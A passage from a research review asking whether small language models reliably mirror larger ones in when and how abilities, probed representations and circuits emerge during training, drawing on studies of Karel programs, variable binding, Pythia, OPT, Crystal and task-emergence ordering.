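Over the second half of training, semantic content correlated strongly with program accuracy (R² between 0.82 and 0.90, depending on the type of probe). But that half has only about ten checkpoints, and both measures mostly rise during it, so the correlation alone is modest evidence that they are connected.

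The babbling phase also shows that probes can mislead researchers who compare checkpoints. About a fifth of the way through training, the model generated the same program for every set of grids, which consisted of nine instructions to pick up a marker. The robot never moves in this program, so a probe can predict its state without learning much. Semantic content was therefore sometimes high before the model could do anything useful, then fell as the programs became more varied.

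### Is the probe doing the work?

A probe could also score well if the activations contained only a list of the starting grids and the operations so far, because the probe itself would learn to execute the list. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the operations meant without changing the programs or activations. In one version they swapped left and right turns. In another they reassigned all five operations, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, for example. They then worked out the new states and trained new probes to predict them from the original activations.

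If the activations contained only a list, a probe should learn the altered rules as easily as the real ones. In fact, semantic content at the end of training was lower under both sets of altered rules:

| Probe | Real rules | Left and right swapped | All operations reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

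The activations match the real meanings of the operations better than the swapped ones. Comparing the real and swapped rules also removes the misleadingly high scores from the babbling phase, because a probe can learn a trivial program under either set of rules.

The most powerful probe still scores 76.1 percent under entirely wrong rules. It might be executing a stored list or converting the real state into the altered one, and the experiment can't distinguish between these. The gaps between the columns are therefore better evidence than any single score, but the gap is only 1.7 points for the two-layer probe with left and right swapped.

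Jin and Rinard also found signs that the model represents operations it has not yet written. The two-layer probe predicted the robot's state two operations ahead with 77.3 percent accuracy. Someone who knew the current state perfectly and assumed it would not change would score 75.6 percent.

These results don't establish that the model uses the information the probes find. Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the operations but did not edit the activations to see whether the model would then write a different program. They also trained only one size of model, so their study can't show whether the three phases would occur in a larger one.

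### Following a chain of variables

The Karel programs have no variables, unlike the four-line Python program in the first section. The programs in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) are much more like it. Each has 16 assignments, such as `k = 2` or `j = k`, followed by a query for one variable's value. Finding that value takes up to four steps along a chain of assignments, and other chains serve as distractions. The four-line program needs two steps, from `b` to `a` to 3.

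Wu and colleagues trained a 37.8M-parameter model on 450,000 such programs. For the first 800 steps, the model learned only that the answer should be a number, and it was right about 12 percent of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56 percent because the model had found shortcuts, mainly answering with the number on the first or second line. Accuracy stayed at that level until after step 14,000 and eventually passed 99.9 percent as the model learned to follow chains of any length in the data.

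To find out how the trained model did this, they changed the number at the start of a chain and ran the model on the altered program. They then copied activations from that run into a run on the original program, one location at a time. If the answer changed to the new number, that location must have been carrying the value. Unlike a probe's score, this result shows that the model uses the value.

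The value moves along the chain from one assignment to the next, mostly in layers 6 to 9 of 12 and mostly through a few attention heads (the components that copy information between tokens). The first-line shortcut never disappeared. When the answer was on line 1, the finished model still sent that number almost straight to the output, and it used the longer route only when the shortcut would have failed. Final accuracy alone does not show that the model still uses the shortcut.

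In both studies, the model learned the form of the answer well before it learned to work out the right one. This is some reason to expect the same order in larger code models, but the details of the middle stage depend on the data. Wu and colleagues' generator favours long chains, and the numbers at the start of long chains tend to be near the top of the program, which is why guessing the first line works so well. Ordinary source files have no such regularity, so a large code model would presumably learn other shortcuts, such as copying the most recent number.

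The mechanism may also depend on model size. In this model, later steps of the chain use later layers, so a model with two or three layers probably couldn't follow long chains in the same way. Wu and colleagues trained only one size, so they can't test this.

They cite Davies and colleagues (2023), who traced variable lookup in a larger model, LLaMA-13B, to nine attention heads and one other component. These act at the last token of the prompt, whereas much of the small model's computation happens at the earlier assignments. The tasks were different, so this doesn't prove that the two models use different algorithms, but it would be risky to assume that they use the same one.

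### The same tasks at six sizes

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained six models ranging from 405,000 to 151 million parameters. Each model learned eight tasks at once: copying, reversing, comparing numbers, finding the parity of a string of bits, sorting, addition, multiplication, and modular arithmetic. Each task had three levels of difficulty. None of the tasks is code, so the results bear on code models only by analogy.

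Billa defined the emergence point as the start of the first three consecutive checkpoints with at least 50 percent accuracy. A threshold on the probability of the correct answer would have placed emergence much earlier, when the models still got almost everything wrong. Models reached the accuracy threshold in 142 of the 144 combinations of task, difficulty level and model size. The two exceptions were the smallest and largest models on the hardest multiplication problems. The smallest never learned them, and Billa stopped training the largest before it was likely to.

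The table gives the emergence points, in training steps, for addition and modular arithmetic.

| Parameters | Addition, medium | Modular, medium | Addition, hardest | Modular, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405K | 5,700 | 6,500 | 7,500 | 16,000 |
| 1.8M | 3,100 | 5,100 | 10,500 | 9,100 |
| 7.4M | 3,900 | 5,000 | 6,900 | 8,100 |
| 25.2M | 3,200 | 3,600 | 11,500 | 6,200 |
| 85M | 3,500 | 3,600 | 7,900 | 6,000 |
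| 151M | 2,600 | 3,500 | 13,000 | 5,800 |

At the hardest level, the smallest model (405K) learns addition 8,500 steps before modular arithmetic, while the 85M model learns modular arithmetic 1,900 steps before addition. Using the 405K model as a proxy for the 85M one would therefore give the wrong order. At the other two levels, every model learns addition first.

The reversal is less certain than those two rows suggest. The 1.8M model learns modular arithmetic first, but the 7.4M model goes back to learning addition first. When Billa repeated the training with three random seeds, the point at which hard tasks emerged typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps, which is enough to account for the gaps at 1.8M, 7.4M and 85M. Even the smallest model, at 405K, does not reliably learn addition first. In another 405K run, which Billa used as the baseline for a different experiment, modular arithmetic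 emerged at step 16,000 and addition at step 19,500.

The trends across sizes are more convincing than any single comparison. At the hardest level, modular arithmetic emerges earlier with every increase in model size, while addition shows no clear trend. At 151M parameters, modular arithmetic emerges 7,200 steps before addition. If increasing size speeds up one ability much more than another, the order in which they emerge can change.

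Size may not be the whole explanation, however. Billa trained the three larger models with a peak learning rate a third of that used for the three smaller ones, so the learning rate changes between 7.4M and 25.2M, which is also where modular arithmetic takes a lasting lead. Training the 7.4M model at the lower rate would take little compute and would help show whether the learning rate contributes.

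Broad differences in difficulty carry over better. At the medium level, every model learns the five easier tasks before any of the three arithmetic ones. The timing still varies, with parity emerging at step 900 in the two smallest models, at 3,700 in the 7.4M model, and at 600 in the 85M model. A proxy can therefore indicate fairly well which of two tasks of very different difficulty a larger model will learn first, but it can be a poor guide to when either will appear, or to the order of two tasks of similar difficulty.

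### Why the warning signals mostly did not carry over

Billa mainly looked for signs in the activations that a model is about to acquire an ability. The best candidate was effective rank, measured separately on each task's inputs. It fell sharply early in training and then recovered. In all 54 combinations of hard task, model size and seed, the low point came before the model learned the task.

The fall in effective rank takes place in roughly the first thousand steps, and the hard tasks mostly take several thousand to learn. Almost any early event would precede them, so the order is weak evidence that the fall predicts learning. Billa accepts that the measure does not predict when one task will be learned relative to another. In an earlier version of the paper, which looked at pairs of tasks whose order differed between model sizes, early effective rank predicted the direction of the change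 only 26 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Linear probes could recover the correct answer from the final layer at checkpoints where the model still couldn't produce it. If that holds for code, a model forms the representation before it first passes a test. Jin and Rinard found that probe accuracy and test performance rose together, but they had a checkpoint only every 4,000 steps and could easily have missed a short delay.

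Billa then studied the 160M, 410M and 2.8B Pythia models, using seven sets of test inputs that included arithmetic, factual recall and random passages of text. The overall pattern of fall and recovery appeared in all three models. Ranking the seven sets by effective rank also gave nearly the same order in each model. At 71 of 72 checkpoints, the rank correlation between the 160M and 2.8B models was above 0.92.

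These patterns might carry over to larger models for fairly mundane reasons. The fall happens within the first few hundred steps, before the models can have learned much about any particular task. The ranking may largely reflect the test sets, since random passages of text are more varied than arithmetic questions in a fixed format and would probably produce more varied activations in any model.

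A warning signal for one task needs a closer connection between the task and the training data. The small models were tested on inputs from the same generator as their training data, so learning a task directly changed the activations for those inputs. Pythia was trained on mixed text with no boundaries between tasks, and some of the test sets had as few as 16 examples. Billa gave this as the main explanation in the earlier version of the paper, which found no consistent signal in Pythia.

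The current version puts more weight on difficulty. If a model learns an easy task during the initial fall in effective rank, there is no gap in which a warning could appear. Billa's results fit this explanation. The easy benchmarks gave no advance signal, while a logical deduction task in Pythia 2.8B gave one about 49,000 steps before the model acquired the ability. But the evidence for an early signal on hard tasks comes from one task in one model, which had reached only 50 percent accuracy when training ended at step 143,000. The two explanations are compatible, and testing more hard tasks with larger test sets would help show how much each matters.

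### Real software tasks at 22.8 million parameters

The tasks described so far are all artificial, partly because small models usually can't do real ones. Dettmers (2026) recalls finding that an open 8B model scored "basically 0%" on SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can fix reported bugs in existing codebases. That score might suggest that nobody can study this kind of ability in a model hundreds of times smaller.

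Chai (2026), in *SWE-PreTrain*, shows that this conclusion is too quick. Chai trained models from random weights on 1.76 million recorded sessions of coding agents, which are programs that let a language model run commands and edit files in a series of turns. The models had no general training on web text or code. They made one pass through the sessions, about 63 to 65 billion tokens depending on the tokenizer, and then attempted 91 of the easier tasks in SWE-bench Verified, once each. Chai compared a standard recipe with an improved one that used a newer architecture and other changes. These are the numbers of tasks solved:

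| Parameters, excluding embeddings | Standard recipe | Improved recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 22.8M | 0 | 3 |
| about 340M | 15 | 23 |
| about 905M | 25 | 34 |

The smallest model has 56.3M parameters in total, fewer than Pythia 70M. With one attempt per task, the difference between 0 and 3 could easily be luck, though the improved recipe was ahead at all four sizes Chai tested. The more important result is that models this small can solve any of these tasks. When Pythia 160M fails at a coding task, the cause may be its training data as much as its size.

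The choice of tasks helped, because Chai selected 91 that at least three earlier models trained on agent sessions had solved. Those models came from the nanoswe project, whose August 2026 models scored from 0.54 percent (at 0.54B parameters) to 11.0 percent (at 5.67B) on all of SWE-bench Verified. The smallest model's score is about the size of the variation between random seeds, but training it cost only about $12 in compute, so a researcher could afford to repeat the training many times with different data.

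This means researchers could, in principle, retrain a model under controlled conditions to study how it learns to do real debugging. However, Chai's results don't reveal what the models represent, because Chai measured the tasks they solved and how well they predicted agents' commands, not their activations. Solving a task may also require less understanding of the program than it seems. In one example, the 22.8M model fixed a bug in xarray, a data analysis library, where a function returned a dictionary instead of a copy of it. The fix took 25 tool calls, but the bug report had suggested returning a copy, so a model could make the change by following that suggestion, without tracking what any variable held.

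To compare designs before running the benchmark, Chai measured how well each model predicted the contents of agents' tool calls in held-out sessions. Chai had earlier found that prediction error over whole sessions ranked models backwards on another agent benchmark, because the sessions include terminal output. Scoring only the agents' commands ranked the models in the right direction. Comparing proxy models by loss can therefore mislead, even when they train on the same kind of data, if the average includes text that has little to do with the ability being studied.

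### What full control buys and what narrow data costs

The clearest benefit of controlling the whole training run is being able to repeat it. In one of Billa's experiments, freezing the output layer of the smallest model for the first 1,000 steps delayed learning of the hardest addition task by 14,000 steps, while freezing the input layer brought it forward by 8,000. With a different seed, both changes delayed learning, so the first run alone would have been misleading evidence that the two layers play opposite roles. Nearly all of Billa's study, including the work on Pythia, took about 231 GPU-hours on consumer hardware, less than a quarter of the GPU-hours for one training run of Pythia 160M.

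Researchers who generate their training data also know what is in it. Jin and Rinard trained only on programs with at least six operations, so when their model wrote a correct program with fewer, that program could not have been memorized from training. This is much harder to establish for a model trained on public code.

But this timing depends heavily on how researchers build the data. In Jin and Rinard's experiments, each program of at most ten operations follows 640 tokens of grids, so very little of the training text is code, which may partly explain the long babbling phase. The learning rate has also fallen below a third of its peak by the time the last phase begins, which may have helped accuracy rise when it did. There is little reason to expect the babbling phase to take up half of training for a model trained on ordinary code.

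Narrow training data also leaves a model with less else to learn. Wu and colleagues' model only had to learn how to look up variables, and Billa's training penalised errors only in the answers. A model trained on ordinary source code also has to predict names, comments, library calls and indentation, and tracking a variable's value helps with only some of those tokens. At 38 million parameters, it might never learn to follow a four-step chain, even though Wu and colleagues' model did so almost perfectly. A small model trained on synthetic programs could therefore resemble a large code model more closely than a small code model does, at least for that ability. But it could also learn a simpler mechanism that a model would not keep if it had to learn everything else in ordinary code. Nanoswe's smallest model was trained so narrowly that it responds to general prompts with shell commands, patches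 or incoherent text.

One way to reduce this risk is to start from a structure that researchers have already found in a model trained on broader data. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, did this with a structure that language models use to count the characters in a line of text. Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in synthetic text and found that the counting structure formed as the predictions became accurate. For code, researchers could work out how a large, fully trained model tracks variables, then look for a synthetic training set that gives a small model the same mechanism. The small model might still develop the mechanism differently, but researchers would at least know that both models end up with it.

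## The order in which abilities appear at different sizes

Researchers can check these small synthetic experiments against public checkpoints of ordinary language models. They can give the same tests to every checkpoint of several models and record when each model begins to pass. This doesn't require looking inside the models, so researchers can compare many of them. But such tests provide evidence about only the two weaker claims from the first section, that models of different sizes go through the same stages and that they reach those stages at the same time.

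### Matching models by loss

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) compared six of Meta's OPT models, from 125M to 175B parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text. They matched the checkpoints by perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens.

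Models of different sizes that had reached the same perplexity made largely the same predictions and had about the same average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks. The larger models were always ahead when compared at the same number of training tokens.

Xia and colleagues also looked at individual tokens. On tokens where the 1.3B model had stopped improving after a tenth of its training, the larger models had stopped too. But the smaller models were still improving on tokens where the 175B model had stopped. Larger models therefore seem to learn what smaller models learn and then learn more.

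The one clear exception was text to which small models assign higher probability than large models do. Xia and colleagues generated it by subtracting the 30B model's probabilities from the 125M model's, which gave sentences that were grammatical but made little sense. The 125M model assigned this text increasing probability throughout training. The 1.3B model did the same at first, then reversed, and the larger models also came to assign it lower probability, so the 125M model ended its training in a stage that the larger models passed through.

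The same could easily happen with code. A small model may still copy the latest number at the end of training, and so answer 5 to the four-line program, while a larger model may have done this only for a while. Studying the small model would then reveal a real stage of the larger model's development, but not that the stage was temporary.

Xia and colleagues conclude that models of all sizes learn the same things in the same order. Their evidence comes mainly from one model family with shared training data, and they warn that averaging over tasks could hide differences on individual tasks.

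### From word frequency to longer sequences

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, covered more kinds of model. They used 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14M to 12B parameters, including Mamba and RWKV models, which have non-transformer architectures. For each word in a large set of English sentences, they compared the model's probability with the word's n-gram probability, which is how often the word follows the previous *n* − 1 words in the training data. For *n* = 1, this is the word's frequency.

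At every size, the models' predictions first tracked word frequency, then two-word sequences, and so on up to five-word sequences. Size did not affect the timing consistently. Larger Pythia models generally went through these phases earlier than smaller ones, but of the two sizes of GPT-2 tested, the smaller went through them earlier.

Smaller models' predictions also stayed closer to plain word frequency at the end of training. Michaelov and colleagues predicted the models' probabilities from three quantities: word frequency, five-word sequences, and how similar a word's meaning is to its context. When the fit was best, these explained 86 to 98 percent of the variation, depending on the model. The fit then worsened, most of all in the largest Pythia models, as those models pulled ahead on standard benchmarks.

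For code, the shared part of this sequence probably ends too early to be very useful. In the four-line program, the text just before the answer is `b)  # prints`, and a five-token sequence reaches back no further than that, so it includes neither assignment. A model could go through all five n-gram stages without linking `b` to `a`.

### Ninety-one tasks in ten models

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* tests the order in which models learn specific abilities. Its "implicit curriculum" hypothesis is that models learn skills in a stable order during pretraining, even though nobody sorts the data by difficulty, and that they learn simple skills before the skills built from them.

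Of the study's 91 tasks, 53 are simple ones, such as copying a string, putting a word in capitals, making a plural, translating a word or adding two numbers. The other 38 are composites, such as writing the *-ing* form of a verb in capitals, so that "run" becomes "RUNNING".

Using 80 percent accuracy as the threshold for emergence, the study finds the emergence point of every task in ten models: four sizes of Pythia, three of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 7B, and two 7B models from the LLM360 project, Amber and Crystal. It follows each model for up to a trillion tokens, then ranks the tasks by emergence point and calculates the rank correlation between each pair of models, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

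The average over all 45 pairs of models is 0.81. The lowest value is 0.64, between OLMo 2 13B and Pythia 410M, and the highest is 0.93, among the OLMo models with at least 7B parameters. Copying and simple questions about what a pronoun refers to come early in every model. Changes of case come next, then word forms, then translation, and finally harder reasoning and many of the composites.

Composites mostly appear after their parts. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite appeared no earlier than either part. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in 3 it appeared before both. The 54 include ties, and because the study sampled only about 20 checkpoints per model, some may be cases where the composite and a part appeared between the same two checkpoints.

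All three of the clearest reversals involve a task that asks for the first letter of a text. The simple version uses a phrase like "the cat went up the tree", while the composites use single words, which may be easier. A task that researchers treat as a component of another may not be a step the model uses to solve it. These reversals are a reason to test whether a code model's ability to look up `a = 3` directly appears before its ability to go from `b` to `a` to 3, as one would expect.

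The study also connects the order to representations. For each task, it averaged a model's activations at the last token of prompts that the model answered correctly. The result is called a function vector. Tasks with similar vectors had similar learning curves. The study could predict the curve of a composite task it had left out by averaging the curves of the other tasks, weighted by similarity. The average R² across models ranged from 0.68, for Crystal, to 0.84. Predictions from simple tasks alone had larger errors in every model.

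This is one of the few results here that tie behaviour to activations, but it doesn't test whether a smaller model can serve as a proxy for a larger one, because the predictions for each model use that model's own vectors and learning curves. A more useful experiment here would use vectors from Pythia 410M to predict learning curves in Pythia 12B.

### What the correlation measures

Some models never reach 80 percent on some tasks. The study ranks these tasks as tied for last, which can raise or lower the correlation substantially.

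Suppose two models fail to learn the same 40 of 91 tasks and learn the other 51 in unrelated orders. The expected rank correlation is still 0.81, because the same 40 tasks tie for last in both orders. With 20 unlearned tasks, it would be 0.52. The shared failures are informative, but they don't show that the models learn the remaining tasks in a similar order.

Ties can also make a good proxy look worse. Suppose a large model learns 60 of the tasks and a small one learns only the first 30 of those. Their correlation is 0.85, even though both models learn those 30 tasks in exactly the same order.

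The agreement fell sharply when the study changed the definition of emergence to a relative threshold, under which a task emerges when the model reaches some fraction of its own best score on that task. The average correlation was 0.53 for half of the best score and 0.50 for 80 percent of it. For one pair, Pythia 1.4B and OLMo 2 13B, the correlation was below 0.1 under both definitions. According to the paper, relative thresholds are misleading for weak models. A model whose accuracy never exceeds 10 percent would count as having acquired the task at 5 percent.

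That objection to relative thresholds is sensible, but they also break up most of the block of tied tasks by giving nearly every task its own emergence point. This could account for some of the drop. Recalculating the correlation for only the tasks that both models learn would help separate the two explanations. Until someone does that, 0.81 is better read as agreement about general difficulty than about a detailed sequence.

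### Crystal as the target

Crystal is the only code-oriented model in the comparison, so it can stand in for the target model. The table shows how well the order in which its abilities appear agrees with the order in three Pythia models and Amber, whose training data are mostly natural language.

| Definition of emergence | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B | Amber 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
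| Above 80% accuracy | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Above 50% accuracy | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Above 80% at three checkpoints in a row | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Half of the model's own best score | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

Agreement rises with Pythia's size under every definition. Pythia 2.8B, which appears only in the main analysis, fits the trend at 0.83. On this evidence, a 410M model is a noticeably worse proxy for Crystal than a 12B model, though it would still show the broad order correctly.

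The share of code in the training data seems to matter less than size. The models closest to Crystal are OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, both at 0.92, though neither is a dedicated code model. OLMo 2 1B is at only 0.76.

A similar trend with size also appears outside code. OLMo 2 7B agrees with the four Pythia models, in order of size, at 0.71, 0.72, 0.77 and 0.84. OLMo 2 1B agrees best with Pythia 1.4B, at 0.92. Small models resemble each other more than they resemble large ones, so a researcher who finds the same order in two small models from different families has learned less about large models than it might seem.

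A general model of the right size may not be a good proxy for a code model, for several reasons.

The most serious problem is Crystal's training schedule. Its first phase, which was almost all natural language, lasted longer than Pythia's entire run, so a comparison at equal token counts covers only Crystal's training before the switch to code. Crystal was still an ordinary language model when it acquired any abilities in that phase. It also had up to 700 billion more tokens in which to learn tasks that Pythia never learned, which affects the ties.

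An emergence point also leaves out later changes in performance. Tao and colleagues report that Crystal's scores on most benchmarks dropped when the share of code went up. On HellaSwag, accuracy fell from about 71 to 67 percent and took roughly 70 percent of the second phase to recover. A task that Crystal learned in the first phase and temporarily lost in the second would keep its early place in the ranking.

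The 45 pairs are also far from independent, because the ten models come from only three developers, and models from the same developer share much of their data or training methods. Amber and Crystal are both LLM360 models, so part of their agreement may be unrelated to the comparison between text and code.

Finally, none of the 91 tasks is a programming task. In the one closest to variable lookup, which has five test items, the model is given a passage containing "X = 5" and must state the value of X. The study is good evidence that a code-oriented model learns everyday language tasks in roughly the usual order, but it doesn't show whether small and large models learn programming skills in the same order.

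### Programming tests across checkpoints

Tao and colleagues tested Crystal on programming throughout its training. The table shows its pass@1 scores, in percent, at the end of each phase. The rows below MBPP give scores on translations of HumanEval into other programming languages.

| | After phase 1 (5% code) | After phase 2 (63% code) | After the final phase (mostly Python and web code) |
|---|---|---|---|
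| MBPP | 8.9 | 31.0 | 36.4 |
| Java | 3.2 | 22.8 | 27.2 |
| C++ | 6.8 | 24.2 | 23.6 |
| Bash | 0 | 10.8 | 7.0 |

Crystal gained most of its programming ability in the second phase, as one would expect from its training data. The table also shows that a small change in the threshold can change the order in which abilities emerge. Going by these three measurements, C++ would emerge before Java at a threshold of 24 percent, but at 25 percent Java emerges in the final phase and C++ never does. The training data don't fully explain the results, because the final phase contained little Java, C++ or Bash, yet Java improved while Bash got worse.

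A model can also make a good deal of progress while its score stays low. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and briefly trained each one further with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and is updated according to the reward for each answer. Two checkpoints both started at 3.5 percent on synthetic arithmetic problems, so they were at the same stage by the usual definition of an emergence point. After the same training, with rewards for correct answers, the best run from one reached 8.5 percent and the best run from the other reached 55 percent.

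Mao and colleagues also tried random rewards. Early in pretraining, neither kind of reward helped much. Later in pretraining, rewards for correct answers worked but random ones did little. Once the model entered mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected data, even random rewards could produce large gains. Scores before the extra training also rose quickly at that point, from 2.5 percent at the last pretraining checkpoint, after 3.9 trillion tokens, to 13.5 percent 5 billion tokens into mid-training.

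The size of the model never changed in these experiments, so the jump comes from the data or other changes in the training recipe. The results are for arithmetic, but programming may well behave the same way. If so, a proxy that has only been pretrained could lack programming abilities that it would quickly acquire with the mid-training its target received. Researchers comparing small and large code models might learn more from training each checkpoint for a few hundred extra steps than from the raw scores, but they would then have to distinguish what the model had already learned from what the extra training taught it.

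### Why there might be a common order

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer one explanation. They propose that a model's abilities consist of many separate skills, called quanta, each either learned or not. Some skills help predict more tokens than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. Larger models learn more skills, in the same order.

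If the *k*-th skill on the list is needed with probability *p_k*, and *L_n* is the loss after learning the first *n* skills, the model assumes the first relation below and derives the second:

*p_k* ∝ *k*^−(α+1)

*L_n* − *L_∞* ∝ *n*^−α

The second line is a smooth power law even though a model learns each skill all at once, which could explain how loss stays predictable while the model's abilities change abruptly. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* grows in proportion to model size. If the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often the skill is needed, *n* also grows with training time, and the model always learns the skills in the same order.

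The hypothesis would explain why small models can show the early part of a large model's development and then stop. It also implies that the order depends on the data. When Crystal's data went from 5 to 63 percent code, the model needed a skill useful only for code 12.6 times as often as before, and a skill useful only for prose 0.39 times as often. A code skill that had been up to 32 times rarer than the prose skill would now come before it on the list.

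A proxy trained on general text could therefore give the wrong order for a code model, even if the two match in size. Skills used in both code and prose, such as copying, should shift position much less. Most of the 91 tasks above are closer to that kind or purely linguistic, which may be why Crystal's order looked so normal.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly from most to least common, while the overall loss fell smoothly. The results were noisier across model sizes than across amounts of data, possibly because the random initial weights affect which subtasks a network learns.

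The pattern is less clean in real language models such as Pythia, where the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes instead of just one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting these tokens takes several skills. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because some combination of skills could explain almost any loss curve.

A stable order could have causes other than frequency. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the quanta model with a "domino" model of learning. The domino model seems to match published scaling laws better on the relative benefits of model size and training time. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes another possible cause, that broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill.

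The difference matters for choosing a proxy because, if frequency sets the order, the proxy needs the same data mix as the target. If prerequisites set the order, a skill should appear after its parts under any mix, and a proxy trained on different data could still show that correctly. The composites in the 91-task study mostly support prerequisites, but a composite is usually also rarer in the data than its parts, so frequency would predict the same result.

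In *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*, Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026) test the order of skills by changing the training data. They trained a 70M Pythia model on several skills at once, giving more data at each stage to whichever skill was furthest behind its target. They then used that schedule to train Pythia 12B on five kinds of simple reasoning problem. Across eight runs, the 12B model needed 39 percent fewer tokens in total to reach all its targets than it did with equal amounts of data for each skill.

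Much of the benefit came from the order of the schedule. In a second experiment, on academic multiple-choice questions, reversing the schedule kept only 6 percent of the benefit, and using the same overall mix of data without any order kept about 10 percent. Choi and colleagues did not assume that the two models would move through the schedule at the same speed, so in the first experiment they gave the 12B model three rounds of equal training to find where on the 70M model's path it should start. The order again transferred to the larger model, but the timing had to be measured on the larger model itself.

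The runs were very short. The eight 12B models trained on equal amounts used about 825,000 tokens in total. The results show that a small model can be used to find a useful order for teaching a few chosen skills, but they do not show that both models would learn those skills in that order from ordinary data. Neither experiment used programming tasks.

### How much varies between runs

Nearly all of these comparisons use one training run per model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) retrained five sizes of Pythia, from 14M to 410M parameters, with nine new random seeds each to measure how much runs differ by chance. The seeds changed the initial weights and the order of the data.

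Average performance was similar across seeds, except that two of the ten 410M runs had sudden spikes in training loss and ended up with clearly worse scores. Someone who used one of those runs as a proxy could have wrongly attributed its worse scores to model size.

Individual answers varied more between runs than averages did. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often two runs of the same size chose the same answers to multiple-choice questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5. Michaelov and colleagues, who used many of the same models, found that the n-gram phases were almost identical between seeds. These findings are compatible because two runs may go through the same general phases and still disagree about a particular question, or about what a particular program prints.

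Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes for seven linguistic properties, including parts of speech and the topic of a text. At every model size, the probes began to improve around training step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by step 10,000. The probe accuracy curves for different sizes had an average correlation of 0.99, and the researchers conclude that small models are a reliable guide to larger ones. This is encouraging for the representations they tested, but curves that all rise over the same period will correlate strongly even if they differ in detail, and the largest model had only 410M parameters.

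It also suggests that much of the early order can't be seen in the 91-task study. Step 10,000 is about 20 billion tokens into training, and the study's checkpoints are roughly that far apart.

Timing can vary widely between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues divided each run into phases using statistics of the model's weights. In the 160M model, the first phase change came at about step 2,000 for every seed. In the 410M model, it came at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of 22,600 steps, even after excluding the two failed runs. We could therefore learn almost nothing about the effect of size from a gap of several thousand steps between one 160M run and one 410M run.

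Van der Wal and colleagues could identify the two failed 410M runs by applying the phases found in the 31M, 70M or 160M models, but not those found in the 14M model. The method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which is too late to save much compute.

Public data on how training varies with the random seed cover only models much smaller than most code models. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten 7B models trained from different initial weights, but its checkpoints are not public. Nobody outside that project can check how much two 7B runs differ in the order in which they learn abilities. It is therefore hard to say whether the gap between 0.70 and 0.75 in Crystal's agreement with the two smallest Pythia models reflects a real difference or only variation between seeds.

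## Circuits and features followed through training

To find out whether models of different sizes use the same method for a task, researchers have to look inside several models at many points in training. The few who have done so mostly found that small and large models develop in similar ways, but they worked almost entirely with English text.

### How researchers find a circuit

Circuit analysis treats a model as a network of attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the activations at each token separately. An edge runs from one component to another if the second takes the first's output as input. The aim is to find the smallest set of edges that can do a task without the rest of the model.

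The method needs two versions of each input. For the four-line program, the corrupted version might begin with `a = 7` instead of `a = 3`, which changes the right answer to 7. The search then goes like this:

1. Run the model on both versions and save the activations. Measure how much the model prefers 3 to 7 on the normal program, using its raw scores, or logits, for the two tokens.
2. Score every edge by how much that preference would change if the edge carried its activation from the corrupted run. Testing edges one at a time is too slow in a large model, so researchers estimate all the scores together from gradients.
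3. Keep the edges with the highest scores and give every other edge its corrupted activation.
4. See how much of the preference is left. If the whole model prefers 3 by 4 points and the criterion is 80 percent, the model must still prefer it by at least 3.2. Repeat with more or fewer edges to find the smallest set that passes.

Researchers call a circuit that passes this test faithful. Passing shows that the model can produce the answer using these edges while the rest of the model carries activations from the wrong program. But a circuit can meet the 80 percent criterion and still omit a second mechanism. Wu and colleagues' small model kept its first-line shortcut after learning to follow assignments, and a circuit found on programs where the shortcut fails could easily exclude that shortcut. Passing is also weak evidence early in training, when the model can barely do the task and 80 percent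 of its performance is close to nothing.

### Circuits in Pythia from 70M to 2.8B

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, applied this method to all 154 checkpoints of Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B parameters. They used four tasks that earlier researchers had already studied in other models:

| Task | Example | Right continuation |
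|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Mary |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | any number above 32 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | are |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | he |

The indirect object task is the closest to looking up a variable, since the model has to choose between two earlier tokens and copy the right one. Pythia 160M does this in three steps. Some heads detect that one name, John, has appeared twice. Other heads use this to steer attention away from John. Name-mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output, while copy suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

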